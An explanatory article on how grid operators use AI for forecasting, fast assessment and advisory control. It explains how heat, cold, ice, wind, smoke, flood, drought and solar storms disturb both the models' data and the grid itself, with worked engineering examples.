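# Robustness of AI systems for power grid control under extreme weather and other environmental disturbances

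## How a power grid is run and where AI takes part

An electric power grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and switches that brings electricity to customers. Companies and public bodies run it from control rooms, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning programs, which derive their rules from past data instead of getting them from an engineer. These programs forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, estimate the results of physical simulations in much less time than the simulations take, and, mostly in research so far, recommend or take control actions. Heatwaves, ice storms, floods, wildfire smoke and solar storms can disturb both the grid and the data about it. An AI system is robust if it maintains its performance in such conditions. How much robustness matters depends on what the system does and who acts on its output.

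### What a control room keeps in balance

Wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce at every moment what customers consume plus what the lines lose as heat. When production and consumption differ, the difference comes out of the spinning mass of the generators, which slow down or speed up, and the frequency of the alternating current moves with them. Its normal value is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. In the first moments after a disturbance, frequency changes at roughly the rate

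df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the surplus of generation over consumption (negative for a deficit) and E is the energy of motion in the spinning machines. Take invented but plausible numbers: a 60-hertz grid with 250 gigawatt-seconds of such energy suddenly loses 2.5 gigawatts of generation. Frequency then falls by 0.3 hertz every second. If nothing responded, it would be 0.7 hertz too low in little more than two seconds, and at about that depth automatic relays in Texas begin to cut customers off.

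*Load shedding* is the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays do it automatically when frequency falls too far, and operators order it when they can't cover a shortage any other way. To avoid it, operators keep *operating reserve*, generating capacity or flexible demand held ready to cover forecast errors and sudden outages. Reserve costs money, and how much a grid needs depends largely on how wrong the forecast might be.

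A grid can balance as a whole and still be in trouble in one corner. Electricity spreads over all the available paths in proportions that physics fixes. In the usual simplified model, the flow on a line between points i and j is

Pᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end (how far its wave runs ahead or behind) and x is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. An ordinary line has no valve. The operator can only change generation or demand elsewhere, or switch lines and substations so that the network takes a different shape. This matters because an overloaded line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree and drop out, which pushes its load onto its neighbours. Voltage needs separate attention. It varies from place to place, and if it sinks too low in one region it can collapse there while the frequency of the whole grid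 looks healthy.

Operators also have to be ready for the next failure. Under the *N-1 criterion*, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Software checks this by removing each line, transformer and generator in turn from a model of the network and recalculating the power flows. A grid with 10,000 components requires 10,000 calculations. Storms can disable several lines at once, but checking every pair of losses would take almost 50 million calculations.

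All of this presupposes that the operators know the present state of the grid, and they know it only indirectly. *SCADA* (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the system that collects measurements from the grid and carries commands to its equipment. Its readings contain errors and gaps. *State estimation* is the calculation of the grid's present voltages and flows from these incomplete and noisy measurements. The standard method looks for the set of voltages x that minimises

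Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the reading that the network equations give for the voltages x, and σᵢ is the typical error of that instrument, so that good instruments count for more. The answer also depends on a correct record of which switches stand open, and the N-1 check starts from it.

The time available for a decision shrinks as delivery approaches. Days ahead, operators decide which slow-starting power stations to run and which equipment can go out of service for maintenance. Within the day, they adjust output as forecasts change; in Texas, a program recalculates each plant's target output about every five minutes. Within seconds, controllers at power stations correct the frequency, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Machines have acted on the grid without human approval for decades. Unlike a learned controller, they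 follow rules that an engineer wrote and can test one by one.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is the AI use furthest from the equipment, because the model doesn't switch anything itself. It uses weather predictions, recent measurements and the calendar to estimate the megawatts expected in each coming hour or few minutes, ideally with a *prediction interval*, a range expected to contain the true value with a stated probability. Operators and market software use the forecast to start plants and buy reserve. A forecast that greatly underestimates demand on a cold evening can leave too few power stations warm and ready.

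Forecasting also has the best evidence of real deployment. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the state's electric load and serves more than 27 million customers. Its August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describes two learned forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, individually and in total, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps, and both update hourly. An ensemble averages several fairly conventional models, most of them built from decision trees. For some extreme weather conditions, ERCOT adds a separate forecast from a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that carries information forward through a sequence. This suggests that ERCOT does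 not expect the ensemble alone to be adequate on the worst days, which also have the fewest past examples to learn from.

The same white paper lists a tool that detects faulty market prices among ERCOT's current uses of AI, but later describes it as still in development, with a rule-based method doing the job meanwhile. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies came from wrong input data to the program that dispatches power stations, and that some could stay undetected for more than six months. Other ideas in the paper were only proposals in August 2025, and ERCOT calls its own assessments of them preliminary. Two of them would be useful in a storm. One would warn operators about weather patterns that raise the risk of error in the forecast of net load, the demand that remains after wind and solar have contributed. The other would learn how the rate of sudden equipment failures depends on outside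 conditions.

Evidence from outside Texas is broader but less precise. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023; 58 of them were system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* used the survey, a questionnaire and published cases to select five uses based on their maturity and the industry's interest in them: renewable energy forecasting, assessment of the grid's stability after a fault, alarm handling, visual inspection of equipment, and relief of congested lines. The survey mixed uses in operation with uses under consideration, so it is better evidence of which uses operators found promising than of which they had put into operation. It also ended too early to provide much evidence about language models in control rooms.

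### Fast assessment with surrogate models

A *surrogate model* is a learned model that approximates a slower physical simulation. Engineers run the simulation many thousands of times and train the model on the results. The trained model takes a description of the network (demand, generation, which lines are in service) and estimates flows or voltages, or simply classifies the case as safe or unsafe. Engineers or operators use this output to decide which cases to simulate in full. A surrogate does not issue commands to the grid, but a dangerous case that it classifies as safe may not be examined further.

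AI appeals to grid operators because of its speed. ERCOT uses a calculation called security-constrained optimal power flow to look for the best generator settings that keep the grid within its limits, both now and after a listed failure. The calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to restrict the scope of its real-time studies, and the white paper names machine learning as a possible way to widen it. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory makes a much larger claim in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, an account of the research programme that the US Department of Energy unveiled in July 2026. He says that the plausible scenarios for a grid can run into the billions while operators evaluate a handful, and that his team's models, which learn from voltages, power and frequency instead of text, work up to a thousand times faster. That figure is Hamann's own, and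 he gave it for planning studies of whether a new data centre can connect to the grid, which take engineers months.

Most of the practical examples are in planning. Southern California Edison, a utility, has worked with the company ThinkLabs AI on learned models of its local networks. According to the company announcement *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Deploy Scalable Grid Solutions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the system processes a full year of hourly flows on more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. An engineer needs about six hours for the data, analysis and report on one customer's project, and because of the backlog a request takes 30 to 35 days. None of these figures measures accuracy. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for similar connection planning.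 A planner who doubts a result has more time to check it than an operator with a line about to overload.

Researchers also propose learned models for state estimation. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, mentions a proposal to use generative models, the family behind today's chatbots, to improve the estimate where measurements are missing. This use deserves more caution than a planning tool does, because the model would supply a statistically probable value where there is no measurement to check it against, and later calculations would start from that value.

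### Recommended and automatic control

Control is the use of AI that most directly affects grid equipment. The AI system takes in the estimated state of the grid, often with alarms and operating procedures, and outputs an action, such as raising a generator's output, opening a switch or disconnecting customers. Some systems only recommend the action and leave the decision to a human operator, while others send the command straight to the device.

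Recommendation has moved from trials into daily use in at least one place. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability in much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines send it more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service, and reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that a set of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps) now reviews more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes. The agents flag anomalies, compare each request with past ones and answer questions about procedures, while human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro is an executive at the company that sells the product, and his figures measure time saved, not how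 often the agents overlook a dangerous combination of outages. Even so, the use he describes goes beyond that in *Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier overview by CAISO staff member Nambiar, which described the organisation as still exploring what the technology might do.

Other work of this kind is at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026), the US utilities' research institute, has an application that lets users ask questions in ordinary language about live and archived alarm data, but it describes the safety of doing so as an open question. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to test operator-support tools with Amazon in a replica of a control centre. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* says the tools could support decisions about power shutoffs during wildfires and supply during a hurricane. A dispatch assistant called GAIA covers normal operation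 and the restart of a grid after a blackout, but *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) classes it as explicitly advisory, with human dispatchers making the final decisions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), which connects language models to simulation software for the companies that run high-voltage networks, also concludes that human oversight is needed, based on the EU's AI Act, and describes its work as a first step.

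Using a learned model to control the high-voltage grid automatically is still a research subject. Much of the work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually shifts toward those that score higher. One application is *topology control*, which relieves overloaded lines by switching how lines and substations are connected. Another changes the lines' electrical properties. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) trains a controller to adjust how readily certain lines carry current after a fault on a single line. With regulators on only five well-chosen lines, the controller came close to the best achievable stability, at a cost more than 95% below that of fitting every line. Each installation costs about $20 million, so the saving would be considerable if the result carries over to a real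 network. But no one has yet developed compatible interfaces for practical use, and an ice storm can do more damage than the single-line fault studied.

Some AI systems already control electricity use on the customer's side of the grid without a human in between. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications that have started to come online in recent years. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other moves consumption to cheaper hours. The report models both for a bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%, while shifting consumption hardly affected prices but improved reserves and reduced sharp swings in demand. A single thermostat that misjudges the cold harms nobody outside its building, but if thousands ran the same model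 and misjudged the cold in the same hour, grid operators would see a sudden change in demand.

### Whether autonomous control is still some way off

In its 2024 assessment of AI in the energy system, the US Department of Energy judged that autonomous control of critical energy systems was unlikely in the near term. As far as public evidence shows, that judgement still holds for the high-voltage grid in autumn 2026. The California agents do not operate switches. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, wrote in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential is enormous but will not be realized overnight. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to engineers' difficulty in seeing why a model recommends what it does.

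The judgement is already out of date for heating controls and flexible demand, if these count as part of the energy system, and regulation does little to stop the boundary from moving further. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electric sector and did not expect standards to keep pace with adoption. In their view, autonomous protection of equipment needs engineering safeguards, above all a *fallback*, the simpler method or human procedure that takes over when the AI system is not trusted.

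An advisory system can also end up deciding a good deal in practice, even when a person has final authority and no one chose to automate the decision. A reviewer in California sees the evidence behind every recommendation, but if the agents miss a conflict, the reviewer gets no recommendation and no evidence to check. To find the conflict, the reviewer would have to redo much of the old 40 hours of work. CIGRE warned that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations.

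### Robustness, resilience and reliability

*Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions are disturbed. Power engineers apply the term to the grid, which is robust if it keeps running when a storm brings down a line. AI researchers use it for models, such as a forecasting model that stays nearly as accurate when some of its temperature readings are wrong. ERCOT's white paper uses the word in both senses. Machine learning is meant to make grid management "more robust", and a few pages later the paper describes a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, as more robust than a single tree.

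*Resilience* is the ability to recover after performance has been lost. A resilient grid restores supply to customers quickly after a blackout. A resilient AI system returns to useful accuracy after a failure, for instance once engineers have restored a data feed or retrained the model. Many power engineers also use the word to include withstanding the disturbance. *Reliability* is how well the grid meets its requirements, above all supplying customers without interruption. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, divides it into having enough supply to meet demand and being able to withstand sudden disturbances. AI researchers also call a model reliable, usually when its answers are consistently right, but here the word refers only to the grid.

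Either an AI model or the grid it serves can fail without the other failing. A forecast may predict demand on a record cold night almost perfectly, yet customers still lose power because the gas plants that should meet that demand have frozen. A forecast may also be wrong by two gigawatts without causing an outage if the grid holds three gigawatts in reserve. In simulations, RAND's researchers found a problem that testing one model on its own would have missed. As they gave more grid operators AI capabilities, the performance of the whole grid began to decline. According to RAND, the operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand these actions and respond.

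Two further terms describe conditions in which a model can fail. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Extreme weather is one cause, but a grid also changes for other reasons. Stewart and colleagues point out, for example, that a data centre's consumption depends on its computing work, not on the weather or the time of day. *Extrapolation* is the use of a model on inputs outside the range of its training data. A demand model trained on summers of up to 40 degrees Celsius extrapolates at 44. Distribution shift can also occur within the training range. If many households install air conditioning, the same model can be wrong at 35 degrees. At 44 degrees, a physical simulation may have wrong inputs, but its equations for the flow of current still apply, whereas a purely statistical model relies only on patterns from cooler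 days.

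## What extreme weather changes in the data and in the grid

Extreme weather can disrupt an AI system through four kinds of change: unfamiliar inputs, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, bad measurements, and an altered grid. Separating them makes the system easier to evaluate, because the same weather can affect different models in different ways. A heatwave may give a demand model temperatures that were absent from its training data. It also lowers the current that a power line can safely carry, which does not affect the demand model but matters a great deal for a model that detects overloaded lines.

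### Four kinds of change

Let x be a model's inputs, such as temperature, hour and recent demand, and let y be the outcome it predicts. The statistical pattern in the training data has two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each outcome is for given inputs. Weather can change either without changing the other.

*Unfamiliar inputs* are a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs. PJM described the long freeze of early 2026 as the worst sustained cold period since the 1990s, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). A demand model trained on the previous ten years would have no example of cold that lasted so long, even if every hourly temperature fell within its training range. A check that compares each input with its past minimum and maximum would therefore miss the problem. People may respond to such cold as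 they did in the 1990s, but the model's training data would not include that response.

Machine learning researchers call this *covariate shift*. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test with hourly readings from two electricity transformers in different regions of one Chinese province. Forecasting models trained on one transformer and applied to the other without adaptation could become much less accurate. This is only indirect evidence about storms, because the test changed the location rather than the weather, and two transformers with different customers may also differ in p(y|x).

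*A changed relation* means that p(y|x) is different, so the same inputs now go with different outcomes. Winter Storm Fern, which crossed the eastern two-thirds of the United States in late January 2026, provides an example. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives two reasons why Texans used less electricity than forecast. Schools and businesses closed, and cloud kept parts of the state slightly warmer than predicted, so heaters ran less. Only the closures changed the relation, because they lowered demand at a given temperature and hour, whereas the cloud made the temperature input wrong. ERCOT did not say how much of the gap each reason explains. The two need different remedies, because a better weather forecast would not have corrected for the closures.

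Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, also treat extreme weather as an abrupt change in p(y|x). They point out that updating the model during the event may not help, because the few relevant samples arrive late and can make the update unstable.

Whether a change belongs to p(x) or p(y|x) depends on the inputs the model receives. If forecasters add the number of closed schools as an input, p(y|x) may be stable again, and a statewide closure becomes a change in p(x) because the model receives an unfamiliar input. The list therefore has to start from the inputs of a particular system.

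*Bad measurements* are inputs or records that are missing, out of date or wrong. They can cause model errors during a storm and, if used as training data, in later models too. *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025), a review by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, notes in a footnote that the generation figures for storms Uri (February 2021) and Elliott (December 2022) exclude unserved demand. A model trained on such figures as if they were demand could learn that consumption levels off in extreme cold, when in fact operators had disconnected customers.

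*An altered grid* has lost lines or power stations, has lower limits, or has a different layout after emergency switching. A model that doesn't receive the state of the network as an input can't distinguish an altered grid from a changed relation. It is listed separately because operators often know which line is out and can give the model that information, whereas a changed relation may depend on something nobody measures, such as how many people stayed at home.

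### Heat and the rating of a line

Hot weather raises demand for cooling and, at the same time, weakens much of the equipment that has to meet it. The effect on power lines is simple enough to calculate. Current heats a conductor, the surrounding air cools it, and its temperature settles where the two are equal. Without sun, radiation or changes in wind, the balance is

I²R = k (T_c − T_a)

where I is the current, R the conductor's resistance, k a constant for how readily the wire gives heat to the air, T_c the conductor's temperature and T_a the air's. If the conductor must not exceed 75 °C, the highest allowable current is

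I_max = √(k (75 − T_a) / R)

The gap is 50 degrees at an air temperature of 25 °C and 35 degrees at 40 °C. The allowable current at 40 °C is therefore √(35/50), or 0.84, of its value at 25 °C, a cut of about 16%.

Suppose a line is rated for 1,000 amperes at 25 °C and now carries 900. A model with a fixed rating would classify it as safe, at 90% of its limit. At 40 °C the true limit is 837 amperes, so the line is about 8% over, and the conductor settles near 80 °C. If solar heating takes up the equivalent of 10 degrees of the gap between the conductor's maximum temperature and the air temperature, the limit drops by 21% instead of 16%. Weaker wind also lowers the limit because it cools the line less, even if the air temperature stays the same. An overheated line sags and can permanently lose strength.

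Utilities have long used one conservative rating per season. On most days this leaves capacity unused, but it becomes dangerous when the air is hotter or stiller than the engineers assumed. FERC Order 881 now requires hourly ratings based on actual and forecast air temperature. According to Power Magazine's *From Tail Risk to Design Baseline* (2026), PJM became the first regional grid operator to apply them in March 2026, using forecasts for 47 weather zones. MISO, which runs much of the grid in the central United States, does not expect to comply fully until 2028.

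If a surrogate model estimates only the flow on each line, operators can compare its output with the new hourly rating. But if engineers trained it to classify cases as "safe" or "unsafe", the training labels depend on the old rating, so they have to relabel the cases and retrain the model.

Heat reduces the capacity of other equipment too. Power Magazine cites an engineering analysis in which a gas turbine loses about 1% of its output for roughly every 2 °C rise in intake air temperature, and about 10% on days above 32 °C unless the plant cools that air. The insulation in an oil-filled transformer ages about twice as fast for every 10 °C the windings run above their rated temperature. FERC's *Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026) adds that high temperatures increase line losses and that a widespread heatwave leaves neighbouring grids with less power to share.

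Temperatures near 50 °C shut down two transmission lines in Iraq on 11 August 2025, and the country lost more than 6,000 megawatts. *Adequate, and Still Exposed* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency for this account but does not give the lines' ratings or loads.

Heatwaves also affect demand records, because some customers use less electricity when asked. PJM's demand reached 162,401 megawatts on 24 June 2025. During the worst hours of that heatwave, customers who had agreed to cut back reduced their consumption by more than 4,000 megawatts, according to Power Magazine. A model trained on metered demand without adding these reductions back will underestimate demand on an equally hot day when nobody asks customers to cut back.

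### Cold and ice

Buildings lose heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, but electricity demand can rise faster than heat loss. Heat pumps become less efficient in the cold, and many have a plain electric heater that switches on when the pump can't keep up. A model that extrapolates from mild winter days can therefore underestimate demand on the coldest days, for which it has the fewest examples.

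Power stations also fail more often. Water freezes in pipes and instruments, and gas supplies run short. FERC attributes 44% of the unplanned outages in Winter Storm Uri to freezing, 31% to fuel problems and 21% to mechanical trouble. Unplanned outages in the Texas grid peaked at 34,290 megawatts during Uri and 13,990 megawatts during the arctic weather of January 2025. Across all the regions studied in the 2025 event, freezing accounted for 18% of the outages with a known cause.

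FERC cautions that the storms differed in strength, location and duration, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to better winter protection. Winter protection probably explains some of it, since Texas has required plants to protect themselves against cold since Uri. If so, p(y|x) has changed for the better, and a failure model trained on 2021 data would now predict too many outages. Operators would then pay for reserve they don't need, but the error wouldn't cause blackouts. The data are also incomplete, because plant owners had reported a cause for only 42% of the January 2025 outages when FERC collected the information.

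Ice causes different damage from cold alone. It distorts the shape of wind turbine blades, so a turbine produces less power at the same wind speed. If a forecasting model's inputs include wind and temperature but not ice, the relation between those inputs and power output changes without any input to account for it. Ice can also slow or block the instrument that measures wind at the site, which gives the model a wrong input.

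Wind power varies widely in cold weather, so cold alone does not imply low output. According to FERC, wind farms across the United States supplied 29 gigawatts in the peak hour of Uri in 2021 and 76 in the peak hour of the last storms of January 2025, compared with 52 in a typical winter hour. Ice, weak winds and the smaller number of turbines in 2021 all contribute to that range, but FERC's figures don't separate their effects.

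Utilities can measure ice directly. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes further training a weather model on records from Hydro-Québec, the utility in Quebec, Canada, collected by weather stations along its lines, masts at wind farms, and icing sensors. Two of the five quantities the model forecasts are the risk of ice on turbines and the build-up of ice on overhead conductors. A utility without such sensors has no local record of ice to train a model on.

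Ice adds weight to power lines and brings down trees. NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told a congressional committee that about a million people, mostly in the Southeast, lost power this way during Fern (Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*). The high-voltage grid stayed stable and its operators shed no load. A demand model would still have received distorted data, because homes without power drop out of the demand readings even though their occupants want heat more than usual. When crews reconnect a street, nearly all its heaters start at once, and demand briefly exceeds the normal level for that temperature.

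Ice and falling trees also break communication cables, and radio and telephone sites stop transmitting when their backup batteries run down. SCADA readings then stop, or the last value stays on the screen as if nothing had changed. Readings tend to disappear where the damage is, so a model that fills gaps with the average of past values is most likely to insert normal values where conditions are no longer normal.

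The N-1 check and other studies start from the state estimate, so errors from bad readings carry over into their results. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that a major disturbance can also set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. An AI assistant that sorts alarms would have to handle them after training mostly on days with fewer alarms.

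### High wind

A wind turbine's output rises steeply with wind speed until it reaches full power, often at 12 to 13 metres per second, and then stays level. At around 25 metres per second, many turbines shut down to prevent damage. A wind forecast error of two metres per second hardly matters at 15 metres per second, but near the shutdown speed it can make the output forecast wrong by the turbine's full capacity.

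Averaging weather forecasts makes wind farm shutdowns harder to predict. Suppose a farm runs at full capacity at 22 metres per second and shuts down before the wind reaches 28, and half the forecasts give each speed. The mean is 25, and a power model that receives only this figure may not be able to determine whether the farm will be running. Averaging the separate power forecasts instead gives 50% of capacity, which a single farm with identical turbines would hardly ever produce in such winds. Shutdowns are also rare, so even a large data set may contain few of them.

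Wind also affects demand, because it draws heat out of buildings. A model without wind speed can't distinguish a windy cold day from a calm one, so it can't explain the difference in demand between them. After Winter Storm Elliott, forecasters in the southeastern United States added wind speed to their demand model. Their error at the hour of peak demand fell from 4.7% in Elliott to 0.5% in a January 2025 storm, according to FERC, though the forecasters attributed most of the improvement to staff experience.

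Strong wind throws branches onto lines and can bring down towers, often several in the same corridor. But it also cools the remaining lines, so they may be able to carry more current than their fixed ratings allow. A model that learned only one of these effects would fail to account for either the danger or the spare capacity.

### Wildfire and smoke

Smoke particles scatter and absorb sunlight before it reaches a solar panel. Scientists measure the effect as *aerosol optical depth*, written τ, and the share of direct sunlight that gets through is

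e^(−τ)

*Changes in anthropogenic aerosols during the first wave of COVID-19 lockdowns* (2024) explains that in light to moderate haze, the share of the direct beam lost is roughly equal to τ. The beam loses about 10% at τ = 0.1, but 63% at τ = 1, so the approximation fails in thick smoke. Panels lose less than the direct beam because some of the scattered light still reaches them.

Solar generation in California fell during the wildfires of September 2020. *Physics-Informed Statistical Modeling for Wildfire Aerosols Process* (2022) reports that average daily generation on the state's main grid in the first two weeks of that month was nearly 30% below the July average. Part of that drop is seasonal, because September days are shorter. Compared with the same period a year earlier, generation was 13.4% lower even though capacity had grown by 5.3%, or about 18% lower per unit of capacity. A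 solar forecast based only on cloud cover and the position of the sun would have missed the smoke and predicted bright days.

Adding smoke as an input helps only if the measurement is accurate, and satellite measurements can be wrong during a fire, when they are needed. The same paper combines data from several satellites and shows that their values for optical depth can disagree. One satellite did not register a fire burning in the northwest of its image.

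*Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (2026) lists smoke deposits on power lines, along with lost solar output, as a burden on the grid. Power Magazine explains that conductive particles settle on the insulators that hold a line away from its tower, and current can then jump across the surface, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind of the fire and under a clear sky. In such cases, a failure model that takes only local weather as input cannot detect the risk.

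Utilities also change how the grid operates to prevent fires. In dangerous conditions, Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility, sets its protective devices to disconnect a circuit at a weaker fault than usual. It reports over 72% fewer ignitions on the affected lines in 2024 than the 2018–2020 average. The settings cover 1.8 million customers, more than half of whom had no outage while the settings were active. Switching the settings on immediately changes which faults cause outages. If an outage model doesn't receive the setting as an input, its training data will mix two grids that respond differently to the same fault.

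### Flood and drought

Flooding is local, but it can take a whole substation out of service, either because water reaches the relays, control cabinets and communication equipment or because operators switch the site off in advance to protect it. All the lines that meet there are then lost together, whereas the N-1 criterion covers only a single loss. The site's measurements can stop at the same time, which leaves the state estimator without the neighbouring readings it normally checks against each other.

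Drought develops slowly and affects whole regions. A hydropower plant's output is proportional to the flow of water multiplied by the height it falls. If drought cuts the flow by 30% and lowers the reservoir enough to reduce the height by 10%, output drops by 37%. A model that uses only river flow to predict output will miss part of this loss.

The Colorado River has come close to this limit. FERC (2026) identified its critical level as a notable reliability risk for the summer. Power Magazine reports FERC's estimate that low water could affect up to 4,500 megawatts of hydropower from August 2026, and its forecast that Lake Powell, one of the river's two main reservoirs, would receive 13% of its average inflow. That would be the lowest since the dam began operating in 1964, so the site's reservoir records would contain no comparable season. These were warnings issued in May, not measured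 losses. Measured Canadian hydropower exports to the United States fell by 28% in 2025, to their lowest annual total since 2004.

Fuel-burning and nuclear power stations depend on water for cooling. In March 2025, the owner of the Braidwood nuclear plant in Illinois asked the regulator to raise the permitted temperature of its cooling water from 102 to 102.8 °F (38.9 to 39.3 °C) for the summer. A plant at such a limit may have to reduce output or stop, even if its machinery is working properly. A model of plant failures trained only on mechanical breakdowns won't include that limit.

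### Solar storms

A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long conductors on the ground. These currents enter and leave the power grid where transformers connect to earth. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) gives their usual frequency as 0.0001 to 0.1 hertz, so one cycle takes between ten seconds and almost three hours. This is practically direct current to equipment built for 50 or 60 hertz.

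The slow current shifts the magnetic field in a transformer's core in one direction. The core then saturates during half of every normal cycle, meaning it can't carry much more magnetism, and the transformer draws a large, distorted current. It also absorbs more *reactive power*, the part of alternating current's power that maintains magnetic and electric fields and supports the voltage. If many transformers do this at once, voltage can collapse across a region, as it did in Quebec in March 1989.

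*Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026) explains that the current in each transformer depends on the network's layout, the resistance of its lines and the transformer's design. The survey also finds it feasible, at particular sites with good instruments, to predict ground currents directly from the solar wind, the stream of particles from the sun. Such a model has learned the grid's layout along with the physics of the storm. If operators switch lines in response to a warning, the currents take new paths and the learned relation may no longer apply.

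Solar storms can also disturb the clocks behind some grid sensors. *Phasor measurement units* record the phase angle of the voltage many times a second and normally take their time from navigation satellites. A clock error Δt produces an angle error, in degrees, of

360 × f × Δt

where f is the grid's frequency. At 60 hertz, 25 millionths of a second become about half a degree. If the true difference in angle between the two ends of a line is 5 degrees and only one clock is wrong, the estimated flow will be wrong by about 11%. A surrogate or control agent that relies on these angles would see a change in flow that never took place.

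Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) warns that extreme space weather can degrade GPS accuracy, and presents a learned model that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, where damage is likely. Less accurate GPS positions don't necessarily mean clock errors large enough to matter for grid sensors, and sensors with good internal clocks can bridge short interruptions. The ground currents caused by space weather are a better-established danger to the grid than the loss of GPS accuracy.

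### Why the changes arrive together

Failures that share a cause, such as one storm, are *correlated failures*, and they are much more likely to happen together than independent failures are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exceptional demand and exceptional plant failures each occur in 1% of all hours. They would coincide for less than one hour a year if they were independent, but could coincide for more than 80 hours if the same cold spells caused both.

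In winter, the gas supply is one link between high demand and power station outages. *Winter Storm Fern, Cold Front Test New York's Grid* (2026), from the state's grid operator, NYISO, explains that homes and businesses have priority for gas in a cold snap, so power stations without guaranteed deliveries can run short when electricity demand is highest. Figures from 21 and 22 January 2025 fit this pattern: US demand peaked at 683 gigawatts, and unplanned outages in the regions that FERC studied peaked at 71 gigawatts. Power Magazine reports that a year later PJM met its highest demand of the Fern period, 140 gigawatts, while outages averaged 18 to 19 gigawatts.

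Extreme weather also changes trade between regions. In the hour of highest demand in January 2025, PJM sent 7,650 megawatts to its neighbours, almost four times its average in a typical winter hour. For a surrogate trained mostly on typical hours, such an hour would combine unusual demand, plant outages and flows between regions, each of which might have occurred in its training data without the others.

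Some of the effects that coincide in extreme weather help the grid. School closures during Fern relieved it. Cold air also raises the limits of power lines, and in January 2025 Florida's grid coordinator used temperature-adjusted ratings to carry more power. A model that leaves out these effects may recommend load shedding or expensive reserve that the grid doesn't need. Heat lowers line limits on the same afternoons that demand is high and turbines produce less.

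### Ordinary days drift too

A small change in average temperature produces a large change in the frequency of extremes. In a place where daily summer highs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, about 1% of summer days exceed 40 °C. If the climate there warms by one degree and nothing else changes, the share rises to 2.3%. Training data from the older summers would then contain these days at less than half their current rate. Warming makes severe cold rarer but not impossible, so training data from only the latest years may include even fewer examples of it.

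The US Energy Information Administration projected in May 2026 that the country's need for cooling in the third quarter would be 5% above the ten-year average, according to Power Magazine. One warm year is not a climate trend, but a forecaster has to handle unusual inputs whether they come from a trend or from chance.

Demand is also changing for reasons other than extreme weather. The same article cites a projection that the load of US data centres will grow from 44 gigawatts in 2025 to 55 in 2026. In Texas, the hour of greatest risk has moved towards 9 p.m., when solar output has stopped but air conditioning and data centres are still running. Power Magazine reports that electric heating should shift New England's annual peak in demand from summer to winter by the mid-2030s. Summer records from the region will then provide little information about the hours of highest demand.

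Rooftop solar panels cause a less obvious forecasting error, which can occur without extreme weather. Forecasters often scale up an old model as a region's total capacity grows. *SolarBoost* (2025) shows mathematically that this adds an error whenever capacity grows unevenly. For example, if a region has 50 megawatts on the coast and 50 inland, and then adds 20 inland, scaling assumes 60 in each place. On a day when fog holds the coast to 20% of capacity and the inland panels reach 80%, the scaled model predicts 60 megawatts, but the panels produce 66.

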